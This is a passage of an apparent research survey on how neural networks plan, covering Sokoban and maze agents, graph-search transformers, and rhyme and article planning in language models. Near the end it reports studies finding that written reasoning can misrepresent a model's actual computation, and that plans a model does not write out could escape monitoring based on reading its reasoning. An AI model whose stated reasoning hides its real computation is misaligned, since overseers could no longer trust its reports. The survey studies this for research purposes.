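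The account is also better at explaining how the network finds a route for one box than how it coordinates four. To save steps, the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how or when the network decides to switch. Small changes that should make no difference, such as moving the agent by one square or altering the shape of an obstacle, sometimes change which plan the network chooses, and its choice doesn't track which plan is best.

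This gap is significant because the order of the pushes is much of what makes Sokoban hard. Finding a path for a single box is close to solving a maze, but to work out that one box has to stay put until another has passed, the network must represent how one plan affects another. Bush and colleagues saw the arrows switch from a contested target to a free one, which suggests that the network does some of this. Nobody has yet traced that step through the weights, so the network may still order its pushes largely by rules of thumb.

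## Mazes and path-finding networks

Pushing a single Sokoban box to its target is much like solving a maze. Researchers have trained networks solely to find paths through mazes, trees and graphs, then studied how the networks choose a route. Networks trained on similar tasks have learned quite different methods, from a tendency to move towards certain places to calculating the path step by step back from the goal.

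### Cheese or corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained by trial and error to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right corner earned almost the same reward.

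When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes went to the corner, and in a few mazes went to neither. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue an unintended goal.

"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports an attempt to predict whether an agent would go to the cheese or to the corner in about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split at some square. The predictions used three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the split still mattered after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that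 can't walk through walls would have no reason to use straight-line distance if it were working out how long each route was, so the agent seems instead to be drawn more strongly to cheese that appears close.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. In 11 of them, high activations mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. The agent's preferred move at the parting square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore also carry a little other information.

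The researchers then changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network, setting one square of one channel to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure control, they averaged the probability of each correct step on the direct route to every square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 cheese-tracking channels. Moving the cheese itself gave more control, so other parts of the network must track it too. Control also weakened for squares far from the route to the top right corner, and the agent remained somewhat drawn to that corner whatever the researchers did.

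The agent's choice of destination therefore looks like a mixture of learned attractions whose strength depends on the maze. But the experiments don't show how the agent finds its way around the walls to wherever the edit sends it. It might trace a route internally or apply local rules learned from many mazes, and editing the destination would work in either case. The edits to the Sokoban network revealed more about planning because they changed the route but not the destination.

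### A map inside a transformer

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) represents mazes as text. The input lists every pair of neighbouring cells joined by an open passage, in random order, followed by the start and the target. The network outputs a path one cell at a time.

Linear probes reconstructed nearly the whole maze from the activations at a single token, the marker after which the path begins, and were most accurate at an early layer. When the network is at a given cell, one attention head draws mainly on cells one open passage away. During training, the networks' performance on new mazes improved at about the time the probes began to work well.

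Yet the networks' paths often went through walls. On new six-by-six mazes with forks, the larger of two networks reached the target 99 per cent of the time, but only 84 per cent of its paths kept to open passages. The smaller one, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target 95 per cent of the time and kept to open passages 38 per cent of the time. Both did worst on the first choice of direction. This is roughly what we would expect from a pull towards the target combined with an imperfect tendency to keep to open passages, as in the taxi network with its goal compass.

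Ivanitskiy and colleagues had only correlational evidence that the networks used the map. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) went further in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, using two larger networks that solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of their mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer collect information about the two cells of each passage at the semicolon that follows them in the input. To find out how the networks store this information, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features. Most of these are zero, so each feature tends to stand for one thing.

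In one of the two networks, a single feature represented each passage. When the researchers switched on the feature for a passage that didn't exist, the network often wrote a path for the altered maze. Switching a feature off to close a passage worked less well. The other network used two features for each passage, one of which was common to all passages, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with probes had failed. In this network, adding a passage worked in 35 per cent of cases. Removing one never worked, because the extra passage in the test mazes made the input longer than any in training, and the network couldn't solve these mazes even before the edit. Yet it could sometimes solve mazes with that many passages if the researchers added the last one by editing its activations.

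### Holding a map and searching it

These edits are good evidence that the networks contain and use a world model, but much weaker evidence that they search. A map shows which cells the network can enter from its current position. Choosing between them also requires information about which one leads to the target, and that may depend on a passage twenty steps away.

A network that only took legal turns in roughly the right direction, as the taxi network did, would still use its map at every step and might well take a new passage opened beside its path. It would pass many of the tests above without planning beyond the next cell.

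An edit far from the start would be more informative. Suppose two corridors leave the start of a maze, and the left one ends at a wall right next to the target while the right one takes a longer route to it. If we add a passage through that wall, a network that searches should change its first step from right to left, while one that reads only nearby passages should keep its original first step. Spies and colleagues pooled the results of their edits, so their overall success rates don't separate distant changes from nearby ones.

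The networks probably do more than follow the crude rule of heading for the target. The mazes had no loops, so each had only one route, and that rule would often lead into a dead end. The networks solved about 95 per cent of the mazes, which suggests that they work out something about where branches lead, but the edits don't show how.

### Working back from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains how one small transformer, with six layers and 1.2 million weights, finds paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes that branch downwards from a root, with at most two children per node. The input lists the connections in random order, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node with no children), and then the root. The network has to write the path from root to goal, with no room for intermediate notes. After training on 150,000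 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

Here is a smaller tree, with 9 as the goal.

```
        1
      /   \
     2     3
    / \   / \
   4   5 6   7
      / \
     8   9
```

At node 1, the network has to choose between nodes 2 and 3. Neither node has any feature that shows it is the right choice, so a rule based only on the next step would do no better than chance. The network instead starts from the goal and works backward.

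| Layer | What it does | Node it has reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores each node's parent alongside it and copies the goal to the last position | 9 |
| 2 | Looks up the parent of 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Looks up the parent of 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Looks up the parent of 2 | 1 |

Having arrived at its own position by way of 2, the network outputs 2. For the following step, it starts again from 9.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of one layer's attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should be harmless, and it almost entirely was for paths of up to five connections.

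The limit is five connections because the first of the six layers does the preparation and each of the others climbs one level. When the goal is further away, the network also uses a second method. While it climbs from the goal, it climbs from other nodes too, and stores these partial routes at positions in the input that it no longer needs, such as commas. The last layers then join partial routes that overlap. If one runs from B to the goal and another from A to B, the network has a route from A to the goal. Replacing the stored routes with those from other trees did not hurt performance when the goal was up to four connections away, hurt it very little at five, and hurt it a great deal beyond that.

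The network also uses a crude heuristic in its last two layers, where it raises the probability of children of the current node that have children of their own. If the goal is still far off, the next step can't be a leaf, so this rules out some wrong answers without identifying the right one. The same small network thus calculates the route up to a known depth and has a heuristic that helps beyond it.

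Working backwards also makes the problem easier than it looks. Each node has only one parent, so the network never has to choose between branches, as it might at every node going down the tree. It looks ahead without comparing alternatives. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyzes the same asymmetry mathematically for one-layer transformers that write out their steps. To give the path from root to goal, such a network first has to write the path from goal to root and then reverse it, so the extra written steps make up for its lack of layers. Brinkmann and colleagues say their findings don't support the claim that transformers can reason in general.

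### When there are several ways back

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so the route backward from the goal can also branch. Saparov, Kim and He (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without loops. The network receives a list of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path between them. They measured each problem's difficulty by how many steps ahead the network must look to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

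What the network learned depended heavily on its training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on these did badly when the goal was five steps away, even though its training included such cases. In another set of training graphs, every depth was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples found the next step almost perfectly, including on new graphs of the other kinds.

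They traced the network's method by changing attention weights one at a time and recording which changes altered the answer. For every node, the network keeps a set of the nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer merges sets. In the path 1→2→3→4→5, one merge extends node 1's set two steps, to node 3, and node 3's set two steps, to node 5. Merging those two sets extends node 1's set to four steps. On a longer path, a third merge would extend it to eight steps and a fourth to sixteen. The tree network needs one layer for every step it climbs from the goal, so the merging network can reach much further with the same number of layers.

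This is closer to search than anything in the maze transformers, since the network in effect works out where each available branch leads and picks one that leads to the goal. But a set of reachable nodes only has to include the goal, not record the route to it, so the network can choose the right first step without representing the steps that follow. That would not meet the first of Bush and colleagues' conditions, which requires a plan made of future actions.

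Another network, trained on depths up to 12, also handled 13 and 14 but nothing deeper. It had enough layers to go further in principle, but training never required the most efficient merges, and the researchers found that it often merged smaller sets than it could have. Like the Sokoban network on long corridors, it had learned a real procedure, but only as well as its training required.

On larger graphs, the networks mostly failed to learn the task at all. When eight-layer networks were trained from 14 random initializations for each graph size, the share that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Adding weights didn't help, and letting the network write out its search one visited node at a time didn't either. Writing out the search needed only a few layers, but it also became harder to learn on larger graphs. The pattern was similar when the graphs were expressed as sentences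 like "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

From this, Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, but allowed that much larger models, better-ordered training or looped designs might work. Their networks were tiny and trained only on this task. Language models have since come close to classical planners on hard PDDL problems by writing long reasoning, so the researchers' pessimism about writing out steps looks too strong for large models.

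### Running longer on bigger mazes

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how far it can search in one pass. A recurrent network can apply the same block of layers any number of times. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy problems and ran them for more iterations on harder ones, where they did better than networks of fixed depth. For mazes, the increase in size was modest, from 9 by 9 in training to 13 by 13 in testing. These sizes count the walls between cells, so a 9-by-9 maze has only five cells to a side.

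Running the early systems for many more iterations made them worse, and some lost maze solutions they had already found. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They fed the original maze into the block at every iteration so that the network couldn't lose it. They also trained the network to improve partial solutions taken from a random iteration, so that it couldn't learn steps that work only at a particular iteration.

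The new network, still trained only on 9-by-9 mazes, solved about 97 per cent of 59-by-59 mazes. Without the second change it solved 83 per cent, and networks without the first change failed altogether. The full network solved 74 of 100 mazes at 201 by 201, and 20 of its 26 failures had only one wrong pixel out of 166,464. It also solved an 801-by-801 maze after 20,000 iterations.

A table of memorised routes could not do this. The network also recovered when Bansal and colleagues let it work on one maze, then replaced its activations with those from a different maze. It returned to solving the first. When they moved the end of a solved maze two steps closer to the start, it corrected its answer within a few iterations. This second test resembles those that change a goal after training, although here the network only had to shorten a route it had already found.

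### Other ways to make a maze harder

Mazes can differ from those in training in ways other than size. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the network from Bansal and colleagues, and another of similar design, while varying two features that had been the same in every training maze. The start had always been at a dead end, so there was only one way to set off, and there had never been a loop.

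The network, trained on 9-by-9 mazes, solved all 100 test mazes at each size tested, up to 99 by 99, when run for 3,000 iterations. But when the start could have more than one open neighbour, its accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, while the rival's fell from 100 to 94 per cent. Adding loops to the mazes sharply reduced the accuracy of both, and running more iterations didn't help.

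The pattern of failures on mazes with loops suggested that the network was using dead-end filling. This method blocks every open square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the end, and repeats until no such square is left.

```
# . . # .
# . # # .
S . . . G
```

In the first round, it fills the third and fifth squares of the top row. In the second, it fills the second square of the top row and the fifth of the middle row. In the third, it fills the second square of the middle row, leaving only the straight route along the bottom. Whether a square is filled depends only on its neighbours, and larger mazes take more rounds, which would explain why the network needs more iterations on them.

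Now remove the wall from the top row.

```
# . . . .
# . # # .
S . . . G
```

No square is a dead end any more, so the method fills nothing and leaves both the four-step route along the bottom and the eight-step route over the top. Knutson and colleagues compared the network's answers with those from dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The answers matched 98.8 per cent of the time, including cases where both were wrong.

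That is unusually strong evidence for dead-end filling, since the network reproduces the method's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The match is imperfect, because dead-end filling works from any starting square and the network doesn't. The method never compares two routes. It removes whatever can't be part of a route, much as the negative values in the Sokoban network erase a blocked path, and what remains is the answer. In a maze without loops, this works as well as searching, so nothing in training favored a more general method.

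One remedy is to put loops into the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues retrained networks on mazes in which each wall had a small chance of being opened, and a one per cent chance was enough to raise accuracy greatly. But the networks then extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match their behaviour to any algorithm.

The results also complicate an earlier explanation of why such networks extrapolate. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that their network settles on a fixed internal state once it has the answer. Knutson and colleagues ran it for thousands of iterations and found that it kept alternating between two states in 79 of 100 mazes at the smallest size and 98 of 100 at 59 by 59. Its answers stayed correct while it did so. The rival network did settle, but it was less accurate on the largest mazes.

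Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) report in *DART* that recurrent solvers are still often unstable on difficult inputs and may run for many more iterations without reaching a solution. They train the solver partly to fool a second network, which learns to tell the solver's answers from slightly blurred versions of the correct ones. They report better accuracy and stability on mazes, chess puzzles and Sudoku. But they define a harder problem as one whose shortest solution is longer. Opening a wall to make a loop never lengthens the shortest route, so by that definition adding loops never makes a maze harder.

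## Planning ahead inside language models

Researchers trained the maze and graph networks to find paths, so any ability to look ahead helped them directly. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of existing text, and it writes one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each. To finish a rhyming couplet, it could improvise, writing the second line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the last word first and write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

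### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, works internally when it writes rhyming verse. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line because the word rhymed and fit the topic of carrots.

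Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features like those in the maze study, and traced which features raised the probability of "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these made those words more likely at the end of the line.

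This trace describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the rhyme instead, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "jaguar". They also replaced both candidate words with "green", which changed the ending only at the line break.

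The planned word also affected the words before it. When the model was about to write "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features typical of comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to lead into "habit" instead. In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" led the model to end its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

Some of these lines lead up to the new word better than others. Injecting "green" after a first line about moonlight produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Injecting it after a first line about a bot named Claude produced "who tried to be helpful and green", in which nothing leads up to "green". Counting endings scores both as successes, although only the first looks planned.

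Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model had no plan in the other poems or their method missed it. They also say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes. The experiments show that Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance, but not how often it does.

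### Two conditions

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why training a probe to predict a later word from earlier activations isn't enough to show planning, although it would take much less work than all this. If a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but the model needs no plan to count in twos.

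They propose two conditions. A model engages in what they call latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that

1. causes the model to write that word, with at least one other token in between, and
2. causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it.

They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That meets the condition for forward planning. It doesn't meet the condition for backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation of Austin probably doesn't cause the model to write it.

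Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions are a weaker standard than the three that Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban. They involve a single target word rather than a sequence of actions, and neither requires the model to evaluate anything. A model could meet both by having learned which words usually come before a given word. The conditions therefore test for something closer to look-ahead than to planning in the full sense.

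They also tested how misleading probes can be, using an experiment from which Dong and colleagues had concluded that language models plan. The model reads the first sentence of a children's story and must continue with a sentence introducing an animal. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four animals Llama-3-8B would choose, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. Probes on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored near 0.6.

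Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually kept its original choice. It also didn't prepare for the animal in the words before it. In one continuation it wrote "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. The activations at the end of the prompt contained information about the animal, but that information mostly didn't determine which animal the model chose.

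### "Accountant", therefore "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used English articles as a clean test of the second condition. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". The model must write the article before the noun, but the correct article depends on the noun. If the model has already chosen "accountant", it can write "an".

They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects that the language model Claude 4 Sonnet had generated and they had checked by hand. Of these, 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. They tested five models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. All five got "a" right more than 80 per cent of the time. The two smallest always failed on "an", the next two did somewhat better,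 and only the largest passed 80 per cent.

The smaller models failed to plan even when they could produce the right answer. This is clearest in a second task, where the model completes a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", where the number is right but didn't influence the verb.

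In the circuit for the accountant example, the features for "accountant" are active at the word "is". They activate other features that raise the probability of "an" as the next token. Hanna and Ameisen tested this kind of circuit in three ways.

- **Removing and boosting the planned word.** Where a model had chosen correctly, they set the features for the planned noun to zero. Where it had failed, they multiplied them by five. Removal made the models worse at "an", and boosting made them much better, even at 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither had much effect on "a", presumably because "a" is what the model writes by default.
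- **Random features.** Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help, so the gains didn't come from disturbing the network in general.
- **Freezing everything else.** The "accountant" features might raise the probability of "an" directly, just because the network encodes the two words similarly. To check, the researchers changed the planned-word features but held all the others fixed. The effects were much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as good. The influence therefore passes largely through intermediate features that promote the article.

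One could still object that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and starts writing it from the beginning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the verb task shows the same pattern, and that nobody would expect a model to have learned "is 1 dog" as one word.

The pattern was weak for Spanish nouns, which take "el" or "la". The models had few planned-word features, and the interventions had little effect. In Chinese, where a noun needs a particular measure word (like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread"), the researchers swapped the planned nouns between ten sentences. The measure word changed to match the new noun up to 52 per cent of the time, generally more often in larger models.

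These experiments provide good evidence that an open model can use a later word to choose an earlier one. But the model prepares only one word ahead, and in English and Spanish it chooses between only two forms of the article. A learned association from each noun to its article would be enough to make this choice.

### Little preparation in longer lines

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on a more demanding task, completing rhyming couplets. They collected 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The largest model produced a true rhyme about 60 per cent of the time.

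The model usually writes the second line in a way close to improvisation, starting with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that respond to an approaching line ending in poetry become active and make the model look back to the end of the first line. It picks up features there for the sound it has to match, and these lead it to a rhyming word.

The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which meets the first condition.

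To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from two lines, one the model had written under this steering and one it had written normally. They then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme when writing the steered line, it should have succeeded more often with that line, but it succeeded about equally often with both. In the larger models, steering had changed the wording before the last word more than random variation would, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier.

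The models showed some signs of shorter-range preparation. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated these features in ordinary children's stories, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Even in the largest model, only about 10 per cent of attempts produced a coherent sentence that led up to the word and included it. "In the night" is a stock phrase, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may promote whole phrases ending in the target word.

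Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives models little reason to prepare. When a model learns to predict a text containing "an accountant", it receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", even if it would have written "a" itself, so its own poor choice never makes the next word harder to predict. Training that rewards a model for its own complete outputs would penalize such mistakes. They did not test this explanation.

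### The same couplet without a plan

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Haiku's activations, so they have looked for the effect in open models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

Their test for planning has two parts. First, a feature that is active early must promote a word that the model writes later. Second, suppressing that feature must remove the later word from the output, and must also change the next token and at least one token between the next token and the later word. They call it improvisation if the feature matters only immediately before the model writes the word.

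By this test, Gemma did not plan its line. Features for sounds and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", contributed to "habit", but the features that favoured "habit" itself mattered only at the final token. This result comes from a single prompt, and Gemma-2-2B is far smaller than Haiku, so both results could easily be right. Since Gemma still produced a rhyme, a good couplet is not evidence of a plan.

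The same model seemed to plan in some programming tasks. One task asks for a formula for tetrahedral numbers, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When Gemma was about to write the first bracket, features for the later "2" were already active. Suppressing them made the model switch to a different, incorrect method. Of 60 tasks the model had solved, the researchers labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, and left the rest without a clear label.

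A version of Gemma that had not been trained to follow instructions solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. It still showed signs of planning, sometimes towards the wrong word. In the tetrahedral task, it was also preparing to write a minus sign, and suppressing this preparation led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training improves the choice of target but does not create the ability to plan, which implies that a model can learn some planning from predicting text.

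A feature that directly influences only the next token could pass the second part of their test. Changing that token will often change the text that follows, and the later word may disappear as a result. The researchers exclude nonsensical outputs, but a sensible output that differs from the first changed token onward would still count. Hanna and Ameisen's boosting experiment is harder to pass by accident, because the intervention has to make the model choose the right word.

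### Information that the model doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models with up to 70 billion weights from three open families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3). For each model, they asked whether a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and whether the model used that information.

As a control, they first trained probes to predict later words in ordinary text. These probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies when predicting eight tokens ahead. Probes did far better in couplets, where the rhyme also comes about eight tokens after the line break. The signal at the line break was clearly stronger than the signal at the first token of the new line in every Gemma-3 model, but only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Judging by the probes alone, planning would seem to appear in all three families as models grow.

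Then they patched the activations. For example, they took a poem whose first line ends in "fright" and replaced its activations with those from the same poem with "fear" in place of "fright". They counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They patched at the last word of the first line and, separately, at the line break. The results for the largest model in each family, and for the next-largest Gemma-3, were as follows.

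| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B behaved like Haiku. Up to about layer 30, the last word controlled the rhyme, and after that the line break did. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, nearly as often as replacing all the activations at the line break in the best layer (63 per cent).

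Each figure comes from only five pairs of poems, and at that best layer the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs. The gap between 67 per cent and almost nothing is too large for this variation to explain. A second method, steering, gave the same result for the largest model in each family. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) had also used steering and, according to Ma and Rui, found that most open models of up to 30 billion weights rely on the last word.

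The results for Qwen3 agree with Hanna and Ameisen's circuit, in which the model retrieves the rhyme from earlier text as it nears the end of the line. Ma and Rui don't know why the models differ, but size alone can't explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as big as Gemma-3-27B.

Their patching test can't distinguish a model that improvises its rhyme from one that chooses the rhyme while processing the last word and stores the choice there, because both would rely on that word. The researchers also measured only the rhyme, not whether the preceding words led up to it. Gemma-3-27B therefore meets Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, but the second remains untested.

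### Early in the network, late in the line

A third study, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), at first seemed to repeat the Haiku result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, the poem's third line ends in "about" and the fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for the "out" rhyme and injected one for "around" at each token in turn. The probability that the model would write "around" next stayed near zero when the injection was at any position except the last, where it rose to 46 per cent.

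This sharp peak resembles the one in Haiku, but Haiku's was at the line break, with the whole line still to come. This one was at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. An improvising model would respond the same way, because a feature that promotes "around" should make "around" more likely as the next word. In the July 2026 revision, Jacopin acknowledges the difference and reports that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models. That fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that Gemma-2-2B improvises.

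Jacopin's broader claim concerns the order of layers rather than words. The models seem to settle on an answer in an early layer, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it, even when it is wrong. When Jacopin injected a contradictory feature into late layers of Gemma, at up to twice the original strength, the output didn't switch. By contrast, the last layers of the chess network Leela sometimes replace a correct move with a worse one.

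The same pattern appeared when Llama recalled facts. Jacopin replaced the activations at the words naming the subject with activations from a question about a different subject. This changed the answer 22.5 per cent of the time in the first four layers and never in the last four. Recalling a fact requires no preparation for a later word, so early commitment is not a sign of planning. The network may not have committed early at all, because by the last layers it could already have copied what it needed to the final token. Jacopin also acknowledges that transformers in general may rarely reverse a strong early preference.

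### What written reasoning reveals

All these tasks involve looking only a short way ahead, from one word in the article task to about eight tokens in a couplet, whereas the Sokoban network represents pushes up to 50 moves in advance. Language models solve much longer problems, but current reasoning models do this largely by writing out steps, with the text from each forward pass becoming input to the next. Weak planning of rhymes in a 14-billion-parameter model is therefore little evidence of how well a reasoning model can plan when it writes out its steps.

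That makes it important to know whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind it. The written reasoning clearly has an effect, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved it. But a model can depend on its written reasoning even if that reasoning doesn't accurately describe how it reaches its answers.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku's description of how it adds two numbers doesn't match how it actually adds them. To add 36 and 59, Haiku follows two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They explain that the model learned to add and to describe addition separately,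 and that it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data.

Haiku wrote that explanation after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to it. Reasoning written before an answer can contribute, but may still be incomplete. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku works out "Texas" internally and then "Austin", without writing the intermediate step. When researchers replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Haiku also uses a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin in parallel with these two steps.

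Reasoning written before an answer can also mislead, and Lindsey and colleagues say it often misrepresents the model's internal reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen describe examples from the same study in which the reasoning was unfaithful and the model was planning towards a particular one-token answer. The model would then have fixed the answer first and chosen the steps to reach it, as it did with the line about the starving rabbit. Hanna and Ameisen could not study this in Qwen-3 because models of up to 14 billion weights struggle with such tasks.

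They point out that unwritten plans matter for safety, because developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning could miss them. They saw little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3, but the planning they did see improved with model size.

Researchers can test whether a model relied on a particular piece of reasoning by editing a step and seeing whether the answer changes to match, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban agent's route. If the answer should have changed but didn't, the model probably reached it some other way.

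## Whether one planning mechanism serves several tasks

The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied sometimes plan for an upcoming noun when they choose an article, and for an upcoming number when they choose a verb. The models could be using one planning mechanism for both, or two habits they learned separately. A single mechanism might also work on tasks the network wasn't trained on, whereas separate mechanisms would work only on the tasks they were learned for. Both kinds of network would score well on familiar tasks, so researchers have to find the parts that do the planning in one task and test what those parts do in another.

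### A test for reuse

Suppose we suspect that a language model, without writing out its reasoning, uses the same attention heads to plan rhyming couplets and to choose the first move in small block-stacking puzzles. We could test this in five steps.

1. Patch activations on one set of couplets to find the heads that cause the planning. A head counts only if changing it changes both the rhyme and the words that lead up to it.
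2. Disable those heads by setting them to their average activation, and check on new couplets that the planning fails.
3. Disable the same heads while the model solves the block puzzles.
4. Do the same to random sets of heads, equal in number and from the same layers.
5. Disable the couplet heads, and then the random ones, during a control task that uses the same puzzles but needs no planning, such as naming the top block of a stack.

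The following results are invented. They describe three imaginary models, X, Y and Z, which get the same percentage of answers right until we disable their couplet heads.

| What we disable | Couplets | Block puzzles | Naming the top block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 70 | 95 |
| 20 random heads | 77 | 66 | 93 |
| 20 couplet heads in model X | 30 | 28 | 91 |
| 20 couplet heads in model Y | 31 | 27 | 45 |
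| 20 couplet heads in model Z | 29 | 65 | 92 |

Model X loses 42 points on the block puzzles, compared with 4 after random damage, and it can still read the puzzles almost perfectly. We would expect this if the couplet heads also planned the moves. Model Y loses 43 points on the puzzles but 50 on naming the top block. Its heads probably do something that all three tasks need, such as finding the earlier words that a question refers to, so its puzzle score probably drops because it loses general language ability. Without the control task of naming the top block, we couldn't tell X from Y. Model Z does as well on the puzzles as it would after random damage, so it seems to plan its moves with other heads.

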